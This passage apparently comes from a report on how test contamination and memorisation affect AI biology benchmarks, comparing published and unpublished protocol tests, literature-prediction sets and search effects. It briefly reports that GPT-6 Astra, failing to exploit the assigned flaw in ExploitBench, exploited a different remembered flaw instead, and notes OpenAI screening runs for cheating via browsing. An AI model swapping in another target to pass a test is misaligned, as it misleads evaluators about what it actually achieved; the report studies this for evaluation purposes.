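The vague instructions test memory almost directly. In one of the team's examples, "500 µL of PBS", a common salt solution, becomes "an appropriate amount of buffer". A model can reason that the amount is missing, but it often can't work out the amount from the rest of the protocol. A model that remembered the original could restore it. The repair scores of 25 and 27 suggest that neither model remembered most of these protocols in that detail. Even those scores may overstate recall, because the judges accepted scientifically equivalent repairs, and a standard amount would sometimes qualify.

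The results for missing steps support the same conclusion. Both models recognised these errors nearly 80% of the time, but their repair scores were only 39. If they had been comparing the text with a remembered original, they should have been able to restore the missing step. They seem more often to have noticed a gap without knowing exactly what belonged in it.

Repairing a contradiction between steps requires no memory of the original protocol, since all the evidence is in the text. For example, a protocol might call for 12 samples and later for enough reagents for 20. Remembering the original would help much more with wrong values and reagents, but the models repaired both types of error about equally well. This is again what one would expect if memory played a modest part, although the two types may differ in difficulty.

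Natural errors are a useful control because they were in the protocol when it was published, so a model that remembered the protocol would find no difference between the text and its memory. If models found planted errors mainly by recalling the originals, they should do much worse on natural ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the correct type for 50.8% of the planted errors and 43.6% of the natural ones, but its repair score was slightly higher on natural errors (39.5) than on planted ones (35.9). With only 259 natural errors, that rise could be chance, but the repair scores don't show the large fall that heavy reliance on memory would produce.

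A different mix of error types among the natural errors could hide a real fall in scores, because DeepSeek's repair scores for planted errors ranged from 23.7 for vague instructions to 47.7 for contradictions. The experts also kept only protocols with one clear main fault that they could correct with confidence. Errors in everyday laboratory work are often less obvious, and some are noticed only when the experiment fails.

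Practice with planted errors helped with natural ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues gave LabCompiler, which uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, notes drawn from 400 planted errors in other protocols. With the notes, it named the type of natural error correctly 76.8% of the time, up from 54.4%, and its repair score rose from 45.8 to 55.5. Some of the improvement in naming types probably came from learning how the testers sorted errors, since experts had put the natural errors into the same four types. The higher repair score is stronger evidence that the notes were useful beyond the test.

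Neither set includes protocols without errors, so the results can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. A system that always changed something could score well on both sets and still damage a sound protocol. Adding the corrected iGEM protocols to the test would allow this rate to be measured with little extra work, because the experts have already written them.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks drawn from real cases in which scientists adapted a published protocol to a new experiment. The model has to propose suitable changes, and the marking scheme is based on what the scientist actually did. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, while the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Remembering the published protocol helps little because the correct answer departs from it, but a model could still recall the adapted version if that had become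 public too. A scientist's choice is also not always the only good one, so a low score may partly reflect sensible changes that the marking scheme does not reward.

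## Published against unpublished protocols: OpenAI's paired tests

OpenAI runs two troubleshooting tests and reports both in its system cards. ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses well-known published protocols, while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished protocols that scientists wrote down from their own work, so a model cannot recall them. If the tests were otherwise alike, a model that relied on its memory of published protocols would do better on ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

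### Two short-answer tests

OpenAI made ProtocolQA Open-Ended by removing the answer options from the 108 public ProtocolQA questions, so a model has to write a short answer. The questions are about glaring errors in common protocols. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out protocols they had personally used, with precise steps, reagents and equipment. Anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to significantly alter at least several steps. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduces a subtle or realistic mistake, such as poor technique in breaking up a sample, and describes the failed result. After independent experts reviewed the set, it had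 52 protocols and 156 questions. Another 12 experts with PhDs took the test to provide a human baseline.

In an invented example, a student extracts plasmids, small rings of DNA, from *E. coli*. In a ProtocolQA-style question, the step that bursts the cells might be deleted from the protocol, and the student finds no plasmid in the final tube. In a TroubleshootingBench-style question, the written steps might be intact, but the student shakes the tube hard after the cells burst, when an experienced scientist would turn it over gently. The shaking breaks up the bacterium's main chromosome, and pieces end up in the sample.

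The table compares scores on the two tests, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the September card for GPT-6. It leaves out GPT-6.2, which OpenAI covered in November in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave GPT-5's scores only as charts, but stated that every model it tested at the time scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

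| Test-taker | ProtocolQA Open-Ended (published) | TroubleshootingBench (unpublished) | Unpublished minus published, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Below 42% | Chart only | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 43.5% | 48.0% | +4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 41.4% | 48.4% | +7.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | 44.4% | 45.3% | +0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | 34.9% | 38.6% | +3.7 |
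| Median expert | 42% | – | – |
| Expert at the 80th percentile | 54% | 36.4% | −17.6 |

The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models did slightly better on the unpublished protocols than on the published ones, the opposite of what recall would produce. The experts did much worse on the unpublished protocols.

The expert figures are rough. Different people took the two tests, and in a group of 12, one person's result can noticeably shift the 80th percentile. OpenAI has also changed its description of the 54% figure. In 2025 it called this the experts' consensus score, which is calculated from the group's most common answer to each question. In 2026 it called the same figure the 80th percentile. These two measures can differ considerably. On another of OpenAI's tests, the consensus score is 80% and the 80th percentile is 63%.

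### How much recall the gap allows

The formula for m, the share of public items that a model recalls, assumes that the public and fresh items are equally difficult. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives (0.435 − 0.480) / (1 − 0.480), or −0.09. A share cannot be negative, so either the gap is due to chance or the public items are harder for the model. The table shows how m changes with the assumed difference in difficulty.

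| Assumption about the published questions | Score expected without recall | m |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6 points easier, as for the experts | 65.6% | −0.64 |
| As hard as the unpublished ones | 48% | −0.09 |
| 10 points harder | 38% | 0.09 |
| 20 points harder | 28% | 0.22 |

Assuming that the published questions were 20 points harder implies that GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 22% of them, while relying on the expert scores gives a result that makes no sense. The two scores are not enough to determine which assumption is right, but they do limit m to at most 0.435, the model's whole score, even if it could solve none of the published questions without recall.

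Chance also gives the gap a margin of error of about 12 points if all the questions are independent. The margin could be as large as 16 points if a model tends to get all three questions about a TroubleshootingBench protocol right or all three wrong.

The two sets also differ in subject and in the kind of error, which may affect people and models unequally. An expert in protein engineering may struggle with a colleague's virology protocol, while a model has been trained on many texts from both fields. This could explain why TroubleshootingBench is relatively hard for experts, even if recall plays no part in the models' scores on either test.

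The way answers are marked may make the published questions harder. ProtocolQA was originally multiple choice, and each correct answer was the best of the options listed. Without those options, a model may propose a different fix that is just as sensible and still be marked wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the multiple-choice version is better evidence of whether it had memorized the items. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that it got 83% of the 108 questions right when it could see the options, compared with 43.5% in OpenAI's test without them. A model that had memorized the published answers could have written them down without seeing the options, and even strict marking would have accepted them because they would match the marking scheme. So the model probably had not memorized the answers to most of these questions, and it seems not to have remembered most of the protocols well enough to restore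 the changed step.

The scores over time suggest the same. FutureHouse released the questions in 2024, so each new generation of models has had more opportunity to train on them. GPT-5 scored below 42%, and the three strongest later models in the table scored between 41% and 45%. If later models had memorized more of the answers, scores should have risen more clearly.

Web access can give a model the original protocol even if it remembers nothing. In OpenAI's GPT-5 testing, ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, scored highest on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. OpenAI blocked a list of sites, used a classifier to flag signs of cheating and reviewed every flagged run by hand. A blocklist can still miss a copy of a protocol elsewhere. Running the same agent on both tests, with and without browsing, would show whether searching helps more with published protocols than with unpublished ones.

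### When a model refuses to answer

OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology requests that people could misuse, and refusals lower the ordinary score. OpenAI therefore also reports an upper limit, which counts every refusal as correct. For GPT-6 Astra, the upper limit is 45.4% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, compared with an ordinary score of 41.4%, and 63.5% on TroubleshootingBench, compared with 48.4%.

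If every refusal was originally counted as wrong, Astra refused about 4% of the published questions and 15% of the unpublished ones. Leaving out the refused questions would give scores of 43% and 57%. The gap between the tests is 7, 14 or 18 points, depending on how the tester treats refusals, and this variation has nothing to do with memory. The higher refusal rate on TroubleshootingBench is also a sign that its subject matter is more sensitive.

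### A random fifth of LAB-Bench

FutureHouse chose 20% of the LAB-Bench questions at random and kept them private to monitor contamination. Because the choice was random, the private questions may be slightly harder or easier than the public ones only by chance, and the margin of error accounts for that. A tester can therefore apply the formula for m without guessing at a difference in difficulty.

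The weakness of this design is the small number of private questions. If the 108 public ProtocolQA questions are 80% of the total, only about 27 are private. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public questions and 65% on the private ones. The margin of error on the gap is 1.96 times the square root of (0.80 × 0.20 / 108 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 27), or about 20 points, so the 15-point gap could easily be chance. Withholding half the questions would have reduced the margin to about 15 points but made the public test smaller. Pooling all of LAB-Bench's tests would help more but could hide contamination that affected only one of them.

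Both parts of ProtocolQA use published protocols, so comparing them still cannot detect whether a model recalls the protocols. TroubleshootingBench rules out such recall, at least in principle, but it lacks the equal difficulty that random selection gives the two parts of ProtocolQA.

More than two years after LAB-Bench's release, no one seems to have published a comparison of a model's scores on the benchmark's public and private questions. OpenAI's short-answer version uses only the public ones.

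OpenAI has published a similar comparison in cybersecurity. ExploitBench is a public test in which models try to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 100% on the public version and 31.5% on the new one, while GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% and 5.5%. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the public scores. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the public version gives credit for partial progress.

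One of Astra's runs on the public version gives more direct evidence. Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. A biology tester could look for similar evidence in a model's written work, such as a mention of a protocol's original temperature when the version the model was given lists a different one.

### Unpublished edits to public protocols

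TroubleshootingBench allows protocols adapted from publications if the scientist changed several steps. These changes protect the test against memorization more when the mistake is in a step the scientist changed. Suppose the scientist in the plasmid example follows a published method but uses different volumes, a different growth medium and a longer drying time. A model that remembered the published method could still identify the hard shaking as the mistake, because the original calls for gentle mixing. Remembering the original would help much less if the question were about the scientist's own drying time.

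Like the harmless edits in BioLP-bench, the altered steps also give a model that remembers the original protocol several differences to choose from.

BenchBench-Protocol, released in August 2026, bases all its marking schemes on unpublished changes that scientists made to published protocols. This protects the answers better than altering a few steps around a planted error, but only while the changes stay unpublished. A scientist who later publishes the experiment will normally describe the adapted method, and later models may be trained on that description.

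Even a model that has never seen the changes may predict them without considering the new experiment. Scientists often adapt protocols in familiar ways, such as halving volumes to save reagents or leaving a reaction overnight for convenience, so a model that has read many adapted protocols could earn some marks by suggesting the usual changes.

A tester could measure this by giving the model the published protocol without describing the new experiment, much as an options-only test hides the question. Any marks the model still earned would come from general habits or from recall of the adapted version. This baseline would make Claude Opus 5's 59.2% easier to interpret.

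### OpenAI's other private biology tests

OpenAI wrote 60 multiple-choice questions with the company Gryphon Scientific on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. Some cover details that a person could learn only by doing the work or contacting people who had. OpenAI calls the set uncontaminated because it has never published the questions. Astra scored 63% with its 16 refusals counted as wrong, below the expert consensus of 80%. It would pass if the tester counted the refusals as correct (90%) or left them out (38 of 44 questions, or 86%).

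Labwork Bench asks models to connect changes in real laboratory protocols with their results. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the benchmark's data as "proprietary and thus uncontaminated". Owning the data does not guarantee this, because a developer can train a model on data it owns. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training in the life sciences, scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The gain may well reflect greater knowledge, but outsiders cannot check whether the additional training data overlapped with the test.

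OpenAI's test on the human protein SHP2 uses unpublished measurements of 411 versions of the protein, each with a single change. A model receives the results for about half of the changes and predicts the rest. Other researchers had already studied some of these changes, so OpenAI also excluded the well-studied ones from the set the model has to predict. Astra's predictions explained about 40% of the variation in the results, short of OpenAI's threshold of 60%.

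A newer test, Bio-Probe, asks a model for the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of it. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet made public, so a model is very unlikely to have memorized them. But with only 21 results, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 points if OpenAI marked each prediction as right or wrong. A model might also do fairly well just by knowing how often scientists' hypotheses turn out to be correct.

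Keeping a test private does not remove shortcuts. The protein-binding test also used private data, but a variable name still revealed the number of true binders.

### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes. In July, OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below the older GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench. It suggested that the test might be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher, or that the drop might be noise. By September, OpenAI was considering retiring the test, but its October *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still includes it.

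It would be strange for TroubleshootingBench to saturate at about 48%. That would mean good answers are marked wrong on roughly half the questions, perhaps because the marking scheme is wrong or because several explanations fit the failed result. The models may instead have stopped improving at this kind of work, or refusals may be hiding their progress, since Astra was right on about 57% of the questions it answered. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to investigate this, because the TroubleshootingBench questions, unlike ProtocolQA's, are not public.

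An outside organisation can provide a partial check if it holds the questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied the virology troubleshooting questions that OpenAI uses and also tests OpenAI's models itself. Excluding refusals, it measured 57.8% for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on its Virology Capabilities Test, which appears to be the same set of questions. OpenAI's own results give about 60% calculated the same way. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), again using the organisation's own benchmarks, describes mixed changes from earlier models. Such testing can confirm that a developer reported its scores accurately, but not that the questions were absent from its training data.

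The claim that a test is uncontaminated usually comes from the developer alone, because outsiders cannot search the training data. The developer may also be mistaken, since a scientist who transcribed a protocol for TroubleshootingBench may have put an earlier version in a thesis or on a laboratory website and forgotten about it. OpenAI could make its claim more convincing by publishing how it searched for such copies and how many near matches it found.

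Testing a model can expose private questions. OpenAI can run TroubleshootingBench on its own models without sending the questions to another company, but an outsider who tests those models normally has to send questions to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI lists information that users provide among its sources of training data, although ChatGPT users can opt out. A contract may also forbid such use, but the tester has to trust the company to comply. If the tester uses a company's model to grade short-answer questions, that company receives the marking scheme as well as the questions.

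Open models avoid this problem because a tester can run them on its own computers. OpenAI could therefore publish TroubleshootingBench scores for other developers' open models without revealing any questions.

Repeated use can make a test less reliable even if its questions never leak. OpenAI has reported TroubleshootingBench scores for successive models since August 2025. If a developer used such scores to choose between versions of a model, it would tend to pick versions that happened to do well on those 156 questions, even though none had seen them in training. New questions for each generation would prevent this, but scores would no longer be directly comparable across generations.

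## Questions drawn from new papers: BrainBench and DBench-Bio

Outsiders have to trust the owner of a private test, but questions drawn from new papers can be public. A model cannot have memorized a result that appeared after its training cutoff, the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Anyone can check when each paper came out.

Drawing questions from new papers rules out recall of a result only if the model's training cutoff and the paper's publication date are both right. A model may still use shortcuts, and some new results are easy to guess from older ones.

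### Real and altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Each abstract is paired with an altered version that keeps the background and methods but reports a different result. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered versions, and GPT-4 wrote another 100. The test-taker has to pick the real abstract, so random guessing would score 50%.

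In an invented item, researchers give mice a running wheel for four weeks and then count the new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The original abstract reports more new neurons than in mice without a wheel, and the altered one reports fewer. The original ends by recommending exercise as a way to gain neurons. The writer has to change that sentence too, because it would contradict the altered result and give the answer away.

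The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ) / t)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model had to choose among ten equally likely tokens each time.

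Fifteen models averaged 81.4% on the 200 items written by people, and every model beat the 63.4% average of 171 neuroscientists. The margin of error is about 3 points for the experts and about 5 points for a single model. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%. To control for memory, the team also discarded answers from anyone who recognised the abstract, but this control has no equivalent for models.

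Accuracy fell sharply when the team showed the models only the sentences containing the altered results, without the background and methods. It also fell when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models were therefore using details of the particular study, not just choosing the more natural sentence.

Some of those details could still be shortcuts. An altered result may contradict the aim stated at the start of the abstract, a clue that disappears when the tester removes the context. The instructions for GPT-4 list contradictions with the conclusion among its common mistakes, so this kind of inconsistency was a real risk. The same items also tended to be easy for different models, with an average correlation in item difficulty of 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. The models may have learned patterns in how experiments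 turn out that people haven't, or they may all be responding to clumsy editing.

### Comparing perplexity with compression

A model that had read the real abstract in training would find it less surprising for that reason alone. Luo and colleagues checked for this with a ratio:

ratio = ZLIB(X) / PPL(X)

PPL(X) is the model's perplexity on text X. ZLIB(X) measures how much information remains after zlib, a standard compression program, has compressed the text. Zlib has no training data, so it can shorten a text only by exploiting repetition within it. If a text is hard to compress but the model predicts it well, the ratio is high and the model has probably seen the text before.

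Suppose two abstracts each compress to 800 bytes, and a model's perplexity is 12 on one and 3 on the other. The ratios of compressed size to perplexity are about 67 and 267, and the higher ratio suggests the model may have memorized the second abstract. A third text that repeats a single sentence might compress to 60 bytes and have a perplexity of 2. Its ratio is only 30, because repetition makes the text easy to compress as well as to predict. Compressed size grows with length while perplexity is an average, so the texts compared should be about equally long.

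The team used the Gettysburg Address as an example of a text that surely appears many times in models' training data, and its ratio showed signs of memorization. The BrainBench abstracts showed no such signs, but neither did scientific papers that the models had definitely been trained on. Meta trained its Galactica model on scientific text that included biology preprints from the second half of 2021 but none from the second half of 2023, and the ratios for the two groups of preprints overlapped heavily.

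The check can therefore detect a text that appears many times in the training data, but it misses a paper that appears once. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store such papers as general patterns rather than word for word. Even so, slight memorization that the ratio doesn't detect could raise a model's BrainBench score, because the two versions of an abstract differ in only a few words and a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1 is enough to decide the answer.

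A tester could use Galactica to measure how much such traces matter. They could make BrainBench items from the 2021 preprints in its training data and from the 2023 preprints that were not, then compare its scores on the two sets.

The team got better evidence against memorization by training models from scratch on neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench items. The smallest, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts. A version with 774 million parameters scored 72%, so a model can beat the experts without having memorized the test papers. Memorization could still explain some of the 9-point gap between this model and the average of the larger ones, although their size and broader training are more obvious explanations.

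The same result makes BrainBench less convincing as a test of reasoning. The model, with 124 million parameters, was tiny even by 2024 standards, and it probably succeeded by learning how results in the field usually turn out. For example, many papers from before 2023 report that exercise increases the number of new neurons, so a model that recalls them can choose the right abstract in the running-wheel item without considering the experiment.

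*Beyond Human-Like Processing*, a follow-up from November 2024, reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Another study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined the judgments of models and experts on the 100 items written by GPT-4. Both studies reuse the original items, so they do not show whether the models' advantage would extend to new papers.

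### Questions that a model writes each month

BrainBench took many hours of expert work, and its papers are now old. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, automated the process so that they could replace the questions every month. Their benchmark, DBench-Bio, uses three steps:

1. Software collects new abstracts from highly ranked journals in 12 fields of biology, such as genetics, cell biology and pharmacology. The first two sets cover December 2025 and January 2026.
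2. A language model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, turns each abstract into one question and a reference answer in short points. The question asks about a cause or mechanism, not about exact numbers.
3. A language model rates each pair from 1 to 5 on whether it belongs to the field, whether it is clear without the abstract, and whether it covers the main finding. A pair needs at least 4 for the field and 5 for the other two.

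Another model then grades the answers from 1 to 5 against the reference. Three experts rated 100 question-and-answer pairs to check the automatic ratings, and also checked the grading. In both cases the statistical test supported using a model in place of a human rater. No experts answered the questions, so there is no human score for comparison.

Yang and colleagues tested 11 models, and all of them scored low on the five-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 models led in nearly every field. Mathematical and computational biology was the hardest field. Extra reasoning before answering helped the GPT-5 models and Kimi-K2 but made little difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 and two GLM models.

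The models that reasoned before answering scored above 90% on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. The DBench-Bio team suggests that contamination may have inflated those scores, and concludes that current models rely heavily on memorization. The comparison with DBench-Bio cannot support this conclusion, because even a model with no contamination would do far better on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions for students, while on DBench-Bio a model must state the findings of new research in its own words.

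Many DBench-Bio questions also omit the evidence needed to work out the answer. One asks how brusatol, a plant compound, slows stomach cancer. In the reference answer, brusatol first binds to the enzyme P4HA2. A model instead proposed that brusatol suppresses NRF2, a protein that protects cells from stress. A compound can act in several ways, and nothing in the question points to P4HA2, so even a biologist could hardly have named it without seeing the data.

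Another question is how melatonin reduces inflammation in astrocytes, a type of brain cell. The reference answer includes less NF-κB and more SIRT1, two proteins involved in controlling inflammation. Yang and colleagues present the model's answer as a typical failure in which a model substitutes general knowledge for the specific finding, but the answer mentioned effects on both proteins, so general knowledge had got part of it right.

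A high score on DBench-Bio would therefore be good evidence that a model can predict new findings without having read them, but a low score is weak evidence about whether the model reasons, because reasoning often could not have produced the answer. Adding the experimental design and some of the data to each question would make low scores more informative.

### A later-dated set for plant genes

*PlantMarkerBench* (Dip, Li and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by including the evidence in the question. It contains 5,550 passages from papers on Arabidopsis (a small plant common in laboratories), maize, rice and tomato. Each item pairs a passage with a gene and a type of cell, and the model has to judge whether the passage supports using the gene as a marker, meaning that its activity identifies that type of cell. The model also has to classify the evidence, for example as showing that the gene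 is active in the cells, or only that plants without it develop abnormally.

With a simple prompt, GPT-5.4 classified the evidence correctly in 65% of 600 Arabidopsis items. That score may be too high, because the published commands for building the dataset use GPT-5.4 to label the passages. Human reviewers later inspected the test items, but they may have left many of GPT-5.4's labels unchanged.

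Dip and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on the papers. They argue that memory alone is unlikely to explain the scores, because many passages mention the right gene and cell type without supporting the link between them. A model that recalls the gene as a well-known marker would wrongly accept such a passage.

The paper also states that models were tested on a separate set of recently published papers, but it gives no dates, number of items or scores. The same passage says that future releases may include later-dated test sets. For now, the later set provides no evidence on whether the models are memorizing or reasoning.

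The design would suit a comparison by date, however, because the same procedure can make items from old and new papers, and each item has a reference to its source paper. A tester could look up the publication dates and compare each model's scores on items from papers published before and after its training cutoff.

### How reliable the dates are

A result often becomes public before a journal publishes it. Suppose the scientists behind the running-wheel study presented it at a conference in November 2021, posted a preprint in June 2022 and published the paper in January 2023. The table shows the cutoffs Luo and colleagues list for the models they tested. All three models with a known cutoff could have been trained on the preprint, although the paper came out after their training data ended.

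| Model series | Training cutoff | First release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | July 2022 | November 2022 | 4 |
| Falcon | December 2022 | May 2023 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | September 2022 | July 2023 | 10 |
| Mistral | Unknown | September 2023 | – |

Luo and colleagues checked three models for signs of this problem. A paper published in January 2023 is more likely than one from October to have had a preprint before the cutoffs, so if the models were recalling preprints, the earlier items should have been easier. The correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03 for all three models. With 200 items, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.14, which rules out a strong effect but not a modest one.

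A more direct precaution is to search for each paper's preprint, conference abstract and thesis, and to date the question by the earliest version. Yang and colleagues do not describe doing such a search for DBench-Bio.

A model's training cutoff may be missing or wrong. Mistral's developer had not stated one, so the training data could have included any BrainBench paper published before the model's release in September 2023. When the cutoff is unknown, the release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer does not later update the model under the same name.

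DBench-Bio is meant to use only papers published after a model's release, but several models came out during the two test months. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and GLM-4.7 came out on December 23. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Max came out on January 26, 2026, after all the December papers and most of the January ones. The risk that these models trained on the test papers is probably small, since training data usually ends some months before release. Yang and colleagues also report similar trends in both months. If the late releases had been recalling December papers, they should have had an advantage that faded in January.

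A stated cutoff may also cover only the main phase of training. Developers then train the model further on conversations and worked problems, which can contain newer material. In BrainBench, the versions trained for conversation scored 2 to 4 points lower than the originals, so there is no sign that later training had taught them the results. This is only weak evidence that current models haven't learned such results in later training, because they go through much more of it.

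A new source can contain old facts. *BABE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its biology questions from recent papers, but also from books and review articles, which mainly bring together earlier findings. A question from a 2026 review may have an answer that has been in textbooks for decades, so the relevant date is when the answer first became public, not when the source was published.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

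A model may score lower on questions from papers published after its training cutoff because those questions are harder. They may concern narrower topics or use gene names that appear in few other papers. Testing several models with different cutoffs can distinguish this effect from memorization. Harder questions should lower every model's score at the same publication date, while memorization should cause each model's score to drop at its own cutoff.

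The table gives invented scores for two models on questions made in the same way from three years of papers. Model A's training data ends in December 2024 and model B's in December 2025.

| Papers from | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 74% | 82% |
| 2025 | 62% | 80% |
| 2026 | 58% | 66% |

Model A was trained on neither the 2025 papers nor the 2026 papers, so its 4-point drop between those years suggests that the 2026 questions are 4 points harder. Model B, which was trained on the 2025 papers, drops by 14 points. Subtracting the 4 points for difficulty leaves 10 points as the estimated effect of that training.

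Without recall, model B should score about 70% on the 2025 questions, which is its 66% on the 2026 questions plus 4 points for the difference in difficulty. It actually scores 80%, so the formula for the share of recalled items gives m = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33.

The calculation combines four scores, each with some chance error. If all the answers are independent, the margin of error on the 10-point estimate is about 13 points with 200 questions per year, and reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 1,300 questions per year. The true margin is likely to be somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions. Few teams could write 1,300 questions per year by hand, but an automatic method like the one behind DBench-Bio could generate them.

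The estimate also assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points. A stronger model's score may fall less, in which case the calculation would underestimate its recall. Testing several models on each side of every cutoff would help, because a drop that moves with the cutoff is hard to explain by question difficulty alone.

Even then, the drop would measure the benefit of training on a whole year's literature. That benefit includes ordinary learning from reviews and news reports as well as recall of the paper behind a question.

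As published, BrainBench and DBench-Bio cannot provide this comparison. BrainBench uses only papers from 2023, and the known training cutoffs of the tested models all fall in 2022. A tester could extend it by giving newer models both the original items and new ones made from 2026 abstracts. Phi-3, which Microsoft released in April 2024, after the papers were public, gives a first hint. It scored 82.5% on BrainBench, barely above the earlier average. Luo and colleagues attribute its good score for a small model to high-quality training data. Without its score on newer abstracts, nobody can tell whether it had also seen the papers.

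The extension would be harder to run on closed models, because the scoring method needs the probability of every token in the abstract. Without them, a tester would have to ask the model which version is real, which Luo and colleagues warn can give less reliable judgments.

### When the model can search the web

A training cutoff offers no protection if the model can look up the paper during the test. For example, *AstaBench* (2025) describes LitQA2, the part of LAB-Bench about scientific literature, as a test of searching full papers. LitQA2 consists of questions about details that are not in a paper's abstract.

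*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which presents a literature search system for AI agents, reports GPT-5.4's results on a version of LitQA2 without answer options.

| GPT-5.4 with | Questions answered | Correct among those answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| EMBL AI Librarian | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |

Web search raised the score by 53 points. It would help about as much on a question about a paper published yesterday, if the paper was online. Testers who rely on the training cutoff therefore have to turn off web access or limit what the model can find.

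The score without search also gives an upper limit on memorization. Most of the LitQA2 questions had been public since 2024, well before GPT-5.4 came out, so the model could have been trained on them and on the papers behind them. Yet it recalled at most 17.6% of the answers in a form that the grader accepted. For this kind of detail, access to a paper during training seems to help far less than access during the test.

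LABBench2 includes a successor, LitQA3, with 168 questions that models answer in their own words. Laurent and colleagues tested models with and without web search and code tools. Their charts show that the tools raised scores greatly on LitQA3 and on similar questions about patents and clinical trials, but less where the answer was in a paper's supplementary files. These tests are partly meant to measure whether a model can find the right paper, so a high score with search is legitimate. It shows that the model can find and read a source, but is weak evidence of what the model could work out without one.

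Some LitQA3 questions are reworded from LitQA2, so evaluators testing models without search should score those questions separately from the rest.

New questions are still useful for testing search systems, because developers can tune a system too closely to a known set. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports such a check on PaperQA2, a system that answers questions by searching papers. The developers first used 147 questions and later added 101 that the system had not been tested on. Its accuracy was similar on both sets, which suggests that they had not tuned it to the first. The result doesn't show whether the language model had memorized any answers, since the system could look up the papers in either case.

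Limiting searches by date is a compromise between banning them and allowing them without restriction. For the December questions in DBench-Bio, Yang and colleagues let models search PubMed only for literature from before November 30, 2025. A single search tool helped little, perhaps because it mostly returned what the model already knew. Systems that planned their searches and reasoned about the results did better.

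Such a limit depends on the dates in the database. If a journal puts a paper online in early November but assigns it to the December issue, the paper could count as new for the questions and old for the search. Limits are harder to apply to the open web, where someone may add a new finding to a page that keeps its original date. A tester can catch some of these cases by checking the search log for the paper behind each question.

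### How long a new question stays new

A question stays new to a model as long as the model doesn't change. Llama 2's training data will always end in 2022, so BrainBench remains a valid test for it.

How long a question stays useful for testing new models depends on the time between a model's cutoff and its release. For the three series with known cutoffs, this was between 4 and 10 months. If the same held today, a question from a paper published this month would be safe for models released in roughly the next 4 to 10 months, provided the paper had no preprint. The interval may now be shorter. It was at least about three months for GPT-6 Astra, which has a knowledge cutoff before June 2026 and was released in September.

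Once a model is trained on data collected after a paper's publication, that data may include the paper and, if the benchmark is public, the question and its answer. This is already a risk when testing current models on BrainBench, because its abstracts have been public since 2023 and its data are online. DBench-Bio avoids this problem by replacing its questions every month. Running the same few older models on every new set would show how much the difficulty had changed.

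## Canary strings in benchmark files

Web crawlers can collect a public benchmark along with everything else online. To help keep it out of training data, its makers can put a canary string, a unique random string, in the test files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. Outsiders, who cannot see the training data, can check whether the finished model can reproduce the string.

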